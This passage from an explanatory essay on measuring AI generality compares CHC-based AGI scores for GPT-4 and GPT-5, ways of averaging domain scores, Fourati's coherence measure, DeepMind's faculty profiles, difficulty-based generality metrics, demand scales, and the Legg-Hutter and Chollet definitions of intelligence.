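| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. GPT-5 solved every kind of mathematics on the test, including calculus, but had no appreciable ability to retain new experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction.

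A score of 100% stands for mastery of everything tested, which the paper describes as the level of a "highly proficient" person and not simply someone with a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short of it. GPT-5's 57% is a share of the available points, not a percentile among people. The points for each domain are capped, which limits how far brilliance in one can make up for failure in another. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics and would gain no more by proving new theorems.

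The definition also has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available. This makes the definition harder to exhaust than an ordinary benchmark, but different graders may reach different totals. The project's website still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have long since overtaken.

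### Are equal weights arbitrary?

The weights given to each ability are partly arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted double, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 52%. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double instead, it would rise to 66%.

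The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is much more reliable than either model's total score. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Weights can change the order of two systems only when each outscores the other in some domain, but they always affect a claim that a system has covered 57% of the distance to AGI.

Equal weights for the domains also mask unequal weights within them. One part of on-the-spot reasoning is "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", as in a card-sorting test psychologists use. GPT-5 scored zero on it. Adaptation is worth one point in a hundred, the same as guessing the missing letter in a word, but someone who cared mainly about general competence would surely give it more.

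The list of domains matters as much as the weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one influential older version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are mostly physical or sensory, such as smell and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. The older version treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as a single ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as two. Merging the two and averaging their scores would raise GPT-5's overall score to 61%.

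*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) shows how far apart two measures can end up after starting from the same theory. It keeps five domains, scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combines them like this:

generality = 0.5 × (average of four cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score)

The four cognitive domains are quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. The fifth domain has a large weight because there is evidence that the body is central to human cognition. A chatbot that reasoned perfectly but couldn't sense or move anything would score 50%, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't deduct anything for its lack of limbs. Both positions are defensible, and more test results couldn't settle the choice between them, because the two positions differ on what the measure is for.

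### Same average, different systems

Suppose one system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, and another scores 81% in all ten. Both average 81%, even though the first system's ability is uneven. Other ways of combining the scores give the two systems different results.

| Rule | Lopsided system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle score) | 90% | 81% |
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 81% | 81% |
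| Geometric mean | 0% | 81% |
| Minimum | 0% | 81% |

The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the mean zero. The median is close to what "most tasks" means in the Levels of AGI. If the scores were percentiles of skilled adults, the lopsided system would be at the Expert level on nine of the ten domains, provided the missing domain wasn't one of the metacognitive prerequisites, while the even system would be only Competent.

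The right rule depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses in practice. A company that can keep an AI away from jobs in the tenth domain may well prefer the lopsided system. But if the tenth domain is long-term memory and the job is to be somebody's assistant for a year, the even system is far better, because nearly every part of the job depends on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing the scores for each domain alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, which fits poorly with taking an ordinary average.

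The geometric mean is also awkward because it is very sensitive to small differences between scores near zero. If the lopsided system scored 1% in its weak domain, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 57%, while a score of 10% would raise it only to 72%. Whether a weak system scores 0% or 1% may depend only on whether the examiner included a couple of very easy questions.

### A measure that penalises weak spots

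Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one rule by averaging over a whole family of them. If a system's scores in *n* domains are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, its generalised mean is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, at *p* = −1. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(*p*) as *p* runs from −1 to 1, or ½ ∫₋₁¹ M(*p*) d*p*.

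He applied this to the domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, using a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above their current figure. The last two columns below give the results of the same formula for the lopsided and even systems.

| Value of *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Lopsided | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% | 81% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 73% | 81% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% | 23% | 81% |
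| −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% | about 34% | 81% |

GPT-5 scores more than 50% on the ordinary average but less than 25% on the coherence score. A system that has the same score in every ability gets the same result on both measures, whatever its level, so the gap between them indicates how uneven a system's abilities are.

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0%, but Fourati reports 16%. He replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that one zero doesn't make the whole mean zero, and his results match a floor of one millionth of full marks. He suggests thinking of this floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no memory test is anywhere near that sensitive. With a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39%, so the middle of the table depends heavily on a number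 chosen for convenience.

The floor also inflates the apparent benefit of fixing a weakness. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. A small improvement in the weakest domain can plausibly be worth more than a large one elsewhere, which is useful advice for developers, but the size of this increase shouldn't be taken seriously.

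As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. These results are much closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. Likewise, GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because percentages on different tests don't share a common scale. Fourati also cites figures showing that GPT-5.1 scores 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 88.1% on a test of scientific knowledge, so it would be possible to find a benchmark that matched almost any number.

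His second example uses 17 benchmarks instead of the ten domains. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, gets a coherence score of 67%, close to its ordinary average of 72%. GPT-5.1 averages 58%, but its geometric mean is 40%, largely because it scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens and 1% on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

GPT-5.1 scored 94% on another mathematics competition in the same list, so it probably scored 1% on this one because the problems were too hard, rather than because it lacks mathematical ability. A coherence score computed from tests of unequal difficulty will treat the limits of a system's capability as gaps in its breadth, and adding one impossible test would lower every model's score. Gemini's 67% also isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24%, because none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a system retains what it learned in an earlier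 session. Fourati accepts that a score means little unless its tests cover all the essential abilities.

### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), has no total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions, such as planning and suppressing impulses. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but mathematics is no longer a domain, and social cognition, which they spread across several domains, is a separate faculty. Under the framework, evaluators should report speed separately for every faculty.

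Evaluators give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers haven't seen and that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they plot a profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms in each of the ten faculties, with a margin of uncertainty for each.

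A general sample is a different comparison group from the skilled adults used in Levels of AGI. A system that knew a little law would outperform most people in the general sample but hardly any lawyers.

Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles. A system below the human median in any of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in each faculty, but the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

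The middle profile is more demanding than it sounds, because few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities are somewhat correlated, however. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one person in eleven. A machine with this profile would therefore be better rounded than most people in the sample, even if it were only slightly above the median in each faculty.

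Burnell and colleagues haven't scored any real system with their framework. They say good tests are especially scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and many existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them. When Burnell and Kelly announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), they invited outsiders to design tests for those four abilities and for executive functions, with $200,000 in prizes. For now the framework is a plan, and it can't be used to measure the breadth of a model released in 2026.

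### Do human categories fit machines?

The CHC domains describe how people differ from one another. Psychologists group two skills into one ability when people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, but the same skills may not go together in a machine. Reading and writing may be one ability in people, but they were at least two in GPT-4, which got full marks for writing and none for recognising letters on the tests from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4 processes text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, so it could compose an essay and still struggle to fill in a missing letter.

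Burnell and colleagues concede that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers or producing images directly. They call their list a starting point. Human categories are still hard to avoid when testing whether a system matches people, because a low score in any of them shows that it doesn't. These categories are less obviously suited to predicting what a system will do at work. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan will fail at long tasks, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

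An AI system may also compensate for a missing ability by other means. Models can take in very long documents at once, so developers paste in whole histories to make up for the lack of long-term memory. They also add internet search to compensate for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality, because pasting in ever more text is expensive and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

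Burnell and colleagues would judge a system by what it accomplishes and test it together with its built-in tools. They acknowledge that if a model can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search, so human participants should at least be able to search too. Whether tools are included could change a score a great deal. For example, a model that writes notes after every conversation and consults them the next day could recall yesterday's grocery list, which is one of the tasks Hendrycks and colleagues use for memory storage. If the whole system is being tested, the model should get credit. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the notes another contortion, but their example only requires recalling the list.

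### Building a broad score one domain at a time

Developers can also train specifically for the domains on a published list. A company could build one component for each of the ten domains and put them behind a single chat window, like the bundle of specialist programs. The CHC definition wouldn't rule this out, because it defines breadth as covering the domains and doesn't require transfer to new conditions, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes.

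The usual precautions only partly help. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or replacing them with similar ones, and Burnell and colleagues want private tests in varied formats. These precautions can detect a model that has memorised answers, but not one that has been trained separately for each domain. Arguably they shouldn't, because such a system can do the things on the list. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain has specialised modules too. The system's high score would be a fair measure of its breadth but a poor guide to its general competence.

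Developers can prepare a model for some domains more easily than others. They can train it on history and calculus in advance, but not on a film that an examiner will choose later. Tests of learning and memory storage are therefore better evidence of general competence than tests of knowledge, and a zero on them is more worrying. Developers can still prepare a model for these tests. If they know that an examiner favors card-sorting puzzles, they can train the model on thousands of them. It may then infer the rule of a new card game quickly without being any better at learning the rules of a new office.

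## How can generality be measured separately from capability?

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to measure generality separately from capability in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They treat an agent as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low, and they measure that level as its capability. An assistant that handles every simple request and no hard ones can therefore be as general as a genius, while a savant who multiplies huge numbers but can't tell the time is capable without being general. Adding up scores across domains can't separate the two, because a system that does a little of everything gets a low total.

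Another aim was to measure the generality of a single individual. Psychology's general factor describes a whole population, not how general any one member is. This problem is worse for AI systems because they have no natural population. Anyone can add a thousand copies of one unusual program to the sample, which will make the ordinary programs look unusual.

### Why variance in scores fails

The obvious way to measure a system's generality is by how much its scores vary from task to task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues test this on two imaginary agents that each attempt six tasks of four questions and get 15 of the 24 questions right. Agent A gets two or three right on every task, so the variance of its scores is only 0.016. Agent B gets full marks on three tasks, three out of four on another and nothing on the last two, so its variance is 0.203 and, by this measure, it is much less general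 than A.

Knowing how hard the questions are changes the comparison. B solves the easy questions reliably and does worse as they get harder. A is as unreliable on easy questions as on hard ones, and it fails every question in one subject. A's scores looked even across tasks only because each task mixed that subject with others.

If the examiner had grouped the questions by subject, A would have looked uneven. If every question had been its own group, the variance would have been 0.23 for both agents, because the variance of yes-or-no results depends only on the proportion correct. Even with a sensible grouping, the method assumes that 75% on one task is equivalent to 75% on another, and that the tasks are about equally hard. If they ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, a perfectly consistent candidate would look uneven.

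### Building the measure

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use difficulty instead of domains. They give every question a difficulty, which can come from the question itself, such as the number of things to remember, or from how other agents did on it. Then they plot the proportion of questions the agent solves at each difficulty. If *h* is the difficulty, the height of this curve is ψ(*h*), which runs from 0 (no successes) to 1 (no failures). Capability is the area under the curve:

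Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Adding a hundred trivial questions to the test would raise the agent's average score but not its capability.

The next quantity, the curve's first moment, weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. For an agent with a clean cut-off at 5, this is 2.5, exactly half its capability. Any other curve with the same area includes failures at easy questions and successes at harder ones, which push the average above half. The **spread**, S, measures the excess:

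S = √((2M/Ψ − Ψ) × Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S. The cleaner the cut-off, the higher the generality, and a perfectly clean cut-off makes it infinite.

Suppose an agent has a breaking point in each subject, and solves every task easier than that and none that are harder. If the exam covers every subject equally at each difficulty, then Ψ is the average of the breaking points and the spread, S, is their standard deviation. So this measure of generality depends on how much the difficulty the agent can handle varies between subjects, not on how much its marks vary.

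Since S has the same units as difficulty, its values on two tests with different scales aren't comparable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore compare it with two reference cases. On a test with difficulties from 0 to *q*, an agent whose success rate is the same at every difficulty has S² = Ψ(*q* − Ψ). The least general agent possible solves only the hardest questions, which gives S² = 2Ψ(*q* − Ψ). Normalised generality, γ, is 0 for the flat curve, −1 for the least general agent and +1 for a clean cut-off. To calculate it, let

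*x* = 1 − S² / (Ψ(*q* − Ψ))

and take γ = √*x* if *x* is positive, or −√(−*x*) if it is negative. (The published formula puts a negative number under the root whenever an agent does better than the flat curve, so the sign has to go outside.)

On a test with difficulties from 0 to 10, a system that solves half the questions at every difficulty has Ψ = 0.5 × 10 = 5 and M = 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25. Its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so *x* = 1 − 25/25 = 0 and γ = 0. A system that solves every question up to difficulty 5 and none above it also has Ψ = 5, but its M is 5²/2 = 12.5. Its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so γ = 1.

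| What the system solves | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Normalised generality γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the questions at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Everything up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything up to 2 (a weak generalist) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything up to 8 in half its subjects and up to 2 in the others | 5 | 17 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Only the questions above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

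Four of these systems have the same capability, but their generality covers the whole range from −1 to 1. The weak generalist has the lowest capability in the table and the highest possible generality.

The fourth system has a jagged profile, with breaking points of 8 and 2, yet its generality of 0.8 sounds high, partly because taking a square root raises every value between 0 and 1. A moderate value of γ is therefore less impressive than it looks. For example, a system that solved 55% of the questions in the easier half of the test and 45% in the harder half would get 0.32, although difficulty would hardly affect its success.

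### Mazes, letters and pictures

In one experiment, 496 people each tried 23 mazes, looking for the route through a lattice that collected the most yellow dots. Their average normalised generality was 0.31, about the same as the 55%-and-45% system. About 13% had negative generality because they did worse on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that these people used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as grabbing dots greedily.

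The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so people who could solve harder mazes were no more or less consistent than others. This is only weak evidence that the two are separate properties, because 23 successes and failures give only a rough estimate of a person's generality, and measurement error pulls correlations towards zero.

The letter-series experiment is more persuasive. Forty-eight people and 12 computer programs worked on 35 problems, each asking for the next or a missing letter in a sequence. Levin's Kt measured the difficulty of each sequence by combining the length of a program that generates it with that program's running time. Some of the programs tested were deliberately naive, such as one that always answered "x", and these had low capability and mostly low generality.

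Two others looked for letters that advance by regular steps. They had high capability, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult sequences of that kind but failed simple ones with other patterns. An average score would have hidden those failures. Among the people alone, generality averaged 0.45 and correlated with capability at 0.36, so more capable people tended to be somewhat more consistent.

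The object-recognition experiment reanalysed data from an earlier study of people, macaques and six artificial neural networks. Viewers saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second, then chose between two clear pictures, such as a zebra and a dromedary. Humans ranked first and one of Google's networks second on both capability and generality. The correlation between the two measures was 0.92.

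Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distrust this figure. The pictures covered only a narrow range of difficulties, so a capable viewer would solve nearly all of them and automatically get a clean curve. The data were also averages over 1,472 people and five monkeys, which hide how consistent each individual was. With two species and six networks, the correlation rests on only eight points. One finding that doesn't depend on the correlation is that people and monkeys stayed above 60% on all the very easy pictures, while none of the networks did.

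The table below includes several of their other experiments.

| Test | Subjects | Mean generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, six networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying flowers, first difficulty scale | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
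| Classifying flowers, second difficulty scale | The same 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 45 Atari video games | 23 AI systems, with a human for reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

Charles Spearman, the psychologist who discovered the general factor, thought that it was weaker among abler people, as if they grew more specialised. Hernández-Orallo (2019) had already asked whether the same is true of AI in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. Restated in the new terms, Spearman's hypothesis is that generality falls as capability rises, and it clearly did so in only one of the rows above. But Spearman's claim was about how test scores correlate across a population, so the correlations above test a reinterpretation of it.

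### The choice of difficulty scale

The flower-classifying programs show how much a measure of generality depends on the definition of difficulty. They sorted 150 irises into three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. The first scale rates a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belong to other species. The second rates it as difficult if a decision tree, which classifies flowers through a series of tests, needs many tests to identify it.

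Both scales are reasonable, but changing from one to the other, with the same programs and flowers, turned a negative correlation into a slightly positive one. On the first scale, a neural network was the most capable program and a type of decision tree was the most general. On the second, the most capable was a linear discriminant (a simple statistical formula) and the most general was a support vector machine (another standard classification method).

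A low generality score may also mean either that the system is erratic or that the difficulty scale doesn't reflect what makes the tasks hard. In the smell experiment, rats had to tell a new scent from ones they had already met, and difficulty was the number of scents to remember, up to about 70. Most rats did almost as well with many scents as with few, so their curves were nearly flat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concluded that the test probably doesn't measure a fixed memory capacity, which seems right. But when the letter programs got low scores, they concluded that the programs were specialised. Telling which explanation is correct requires looking at the failures as well as the score. The same caution applies to the flat curve that METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5's success on tasks of different lengths.

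When a task has no obvious built-in difficulty, researchers can calculate one from other agents' results. In a chess tournament, for example, a game's difficulty can be the opponent's final score. But this makes the metric depend on a population again, which it was supposed to avoid. The method is also somewhat circular, because if "easy" means "most of these agents succeeded", most of these agents will be good at the easy tasks. That may be why mean generality was between 0.73 and 0.91 in nearly all experiments of this type, and between 0.28 and 0.54 in the others, except the one on flowers.

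The score also depends on the choice of questions. A high score on the maze test shows that someone is consistent at mazes, not that they can write a letter. If every question were about Go, a superhuman Go program could get the maximum score of 1 even though it plays only one game. The metric reveals specialisation only if the test includes easy questions of the kinds the system can't do, and it doesn't identify which kinds those are. A system that knows half the subjects perfectly and one that succeeds at random on half the questions have identical flat curves, but the difference matters when deciding where to use them.

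A test of generality in the ordinary sense therefore has to draw questions from many fields. That requires a common scale of difficulty, because the experiments above don't show that a maze of difficulty 12 is as hard as a letter series of difficulty 12.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to provide such a scale. The group includes Hernández-Orallo and released a first version of the work in 2025. They rate each question on 18 scales according to what it requires of whoever answers it. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take to complete. (A separate figure records how hard it is to guess the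 answer.)

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". In one puzzle for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The puzzle might rate a 4 for understanding other minds but a 0 for reasoning about quantities. The scale for time separates hard questions from long ones. Ten simple additions are easier to get wrong than one, but they require no better arithmetic.

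To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed for a tenth as many people to be able to answer questions at each level as at the level below. About one person in ten could answer a question at level 2, and about one in a thousand at level 4. This was a rule of thumb, not based on testing people, and they say future work could calibrate it properly. They describe the scales as independent of any population. A model's scores don't depend on which other AI models are tested, but the levels still depend on what people find difficult, which may differ from what machines find difficult.

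The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the 18 scales. This produced about 290,000 ratings, far more than people could have done at reasonable cost. Five people then checked a sample of 900 ratings. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the answers the five settled on averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. All five had co-written the paper, so this wasn't an independent check.

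### What the demand scales revealed

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, answered 10% of the questions correctly, and the strongest, o1, answered 84%. For each scale, the researchers selected the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating and plotted the model's success against the level of demand. A model's ability on that scale is the area under a smooth curve fitted to these points. This area usually equals the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time.

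The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If the researchers had put 500 copies of each level-5 question into the test, the model's average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

Comparing a model's abilities with a test's demands can explain results that look contradictory. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands 2 or less on the same scales, while the OlymMATH questions often demand 4 or 5. Either score alone could mislead someone about whether the model can reason mathematically.

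The ratings also suggest that many benchmarks are poor measures of the abilities their makers say they test. By Zhou and colleagues' criteria, a good benchmark has questions that range widely in how much they demand of the intended ability and demand little of any other. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. For example, questions from a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning varied mostly in how much knowledge of applied and social science they demanded. A researcher who measures breadth with one benchmark per domain may therefore be measuring the same few abilities several times.

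Larger models mainly had more knowledge than smaller ones. Models that reason at length before answering were much better at logic and quantities and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. Success fell sharply as demands on attention rose, but only gradually as demands on social-science knowledge rose, so a model's ability in social science is a worse guide to which questions it will get right than its ability in attention.

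Zhou and colleagues publish each model's scores on 18 abilities but don't combine them into a single measure of generality. One could use the standard deviation of the 18 scores, with a smaller value meaning more even abilities. But that would make sense only if a 4 in logic is equivalent to a 4 in social science, which nobody has yet established.

### Predicting success on new questions

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly, using only the question's ratings, including the one for guessing. They measured how often a question the model got right had a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Random estimates would put the two in the correct order 50% of the time.

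The program was correct about 84% of the time on the kinds of task it had trained on, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the full text of each question was also correct about 84% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 79% on new ones. The language model needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the simple program needed about four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed.

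These results are useful because a company could send a question to a person when its AI was likely to fail. But the predictor still puts one pair in four in the wrong order on a new benchmark, which is a high error rate. Some of these errors probably occur because the 20 benchmarks don't cover every combination of demands. The researchers also left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, as much office work does.

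The test also has few good questions at level 5 or above, so the ability estimates for the strongest models are partly guesses. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model's success falls to zero by level 20 and gave this assumption half the weight in the fit. Any estimate above 5 depends heavily on that assumption. The strongest model they tested, o1, dates from 2024, and testing newer models would require harder questions and probably higher levels.

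Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to pick small sets of questions for evaluating models more cheaply. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of Zhou's co-authors, proposes adding scales for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

### Present skill and the ability to learn

Both methods measure what a system can already do. With a wide enough pool of questions, a bundle of specialist programs that solved everything up to difficulty 9 would have a capability of 9 and a normalised generality of 1. An able novice who solved everything up to difficulty 2 would also have a generality of 1. Neither figure shows which of them would cope with a new kind of tax.

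The predictions for new benchmarks don't fill this gap, because although those benchmarks were new to the program making the predictions, the language model answering the questions may have seen thousands like them in training. The scale for unusual questions comes closer, because a high rating means a question is unlikely to have appeared in books or on the internet. But GPT-4o assigned those ratings from the question alone, without searching any model's training data.

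Hernández-Orallo and colleagues limited their experiments to existing skills but think the metric could also apply to learning. The tasks would have to be acts of learning, and their difficulty would depend on how much practice, information or teaching the learner received. It would also depend on what the learner already knew, since an animal, for example, has to recognise food before it can learn where to find it. Because a task's difficulty would not be fixed, a map of which skills depend on which others would have to replace the single scale. They expect that working this out will take years.

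## How is competence at unfamiliar tasks measured?

To find out whether a system can cope with something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of tax, an evaluator has to test it on tasks it has never seen. But a task that is new to the evaluator may still resemble thousands of examples in the system's training data, and a system that fails at its first attempt may succeed after an hour's practice. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as new and how much practice to allow.

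### One score for every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. They define an agent's intelligence as how well it does across every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated stock market. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in. It has to learn the rules as it goes, and any reward it misses while learning lowers its score. The formula is

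Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 30.

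Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and an equal average would run into the no-free-lunch theorem. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is the best one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal. The appeal is open to doubt, because the data support two hypotheses equally if both fit equally well, even if one is shorter. Oddly, under this weighting an agent could also score well by mastering tiny puzzles but no human job. Simulating the job of running a restaurant, for example, would take an enormous program, so that job counts for almost nothing.

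Nobody can calculate this score exactly. To be sure of K(μ), you would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those never finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimated the score by using randomly generated programs as environments. Their estimate depends on the programming language, because an environment that is short to write in one language may be long in another. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, also uses automatically generated environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that this test can accommodate agents that work at different speeds.

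Even an exact score would combine capability and generality in a single number. Suppose there were only three environments, which took 1, 2 and 3 bits to describe and so had weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that always succeeds in the simplest environment and never in the others would score 1/2, as would an agent that succeeds four times in seven in all three. If difficulty is equated with complexity, the generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would rate the first agent as weak but perfectly general, and the second as more capable but erratic.

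### Skill that developers can buy

Legg and Hutter's score also doesn't reflect where an agent's skill came from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. Playing chess well is evidence that a person can learn, but a program's skill at chess may reflect only the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet thinks people in AI confuse the researchers' intelligence with the program's when they make the common complaint that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something.

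He proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. His definition has four ingredients besides the skill itself. **Scope** is the range of tasks in question, which for Chollet means the kinds of task people can learn, and not everything a computer could simulate. **Priors** are whatever the learner already has, at the start, that helps with the task. **Experience** is the new and relevant information it receives while learning, so hearing the same lesson twice adds little. **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the final test goes beyond what the learner practised. If we leave out some weights, the relation is

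intelligence = average over the scope of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose Luca, who speaks Italian, and Mei, who speaks only Mandarin, take the same Spanish course. Both get 8 out of 10 in an exam with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. In invented units, Luca arrived with 6 units of useful knowledge and gained 2 from the course, while Mei arrived with 1 and gained 3. Multiplying each score by the difficulty and dividing by total knowledge gives 8 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.5 for Luca and 8 × 0.5 / 4 = 1 for Mei, so Mei used what she knew twice as efficiently. If the exam only repeated sentences from the textbook, its generalisation difficulty would be close to zero, and the scores would be almost no evidence of how well either of them learns.

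An employer who needs a Spanish speaker has no reason to prefer Mei. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when you only want a system to do the task as specified, but his measure matters when the task may change.

Chollet's full definition expresses these quantities in terms of the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate this score exactly either. But the formula can still guide the design of a test. The tasks should rely only on knowledge everyone has and come with very few examples. They should also be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, because developers could otherwise build in the answers.

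### From grids to games

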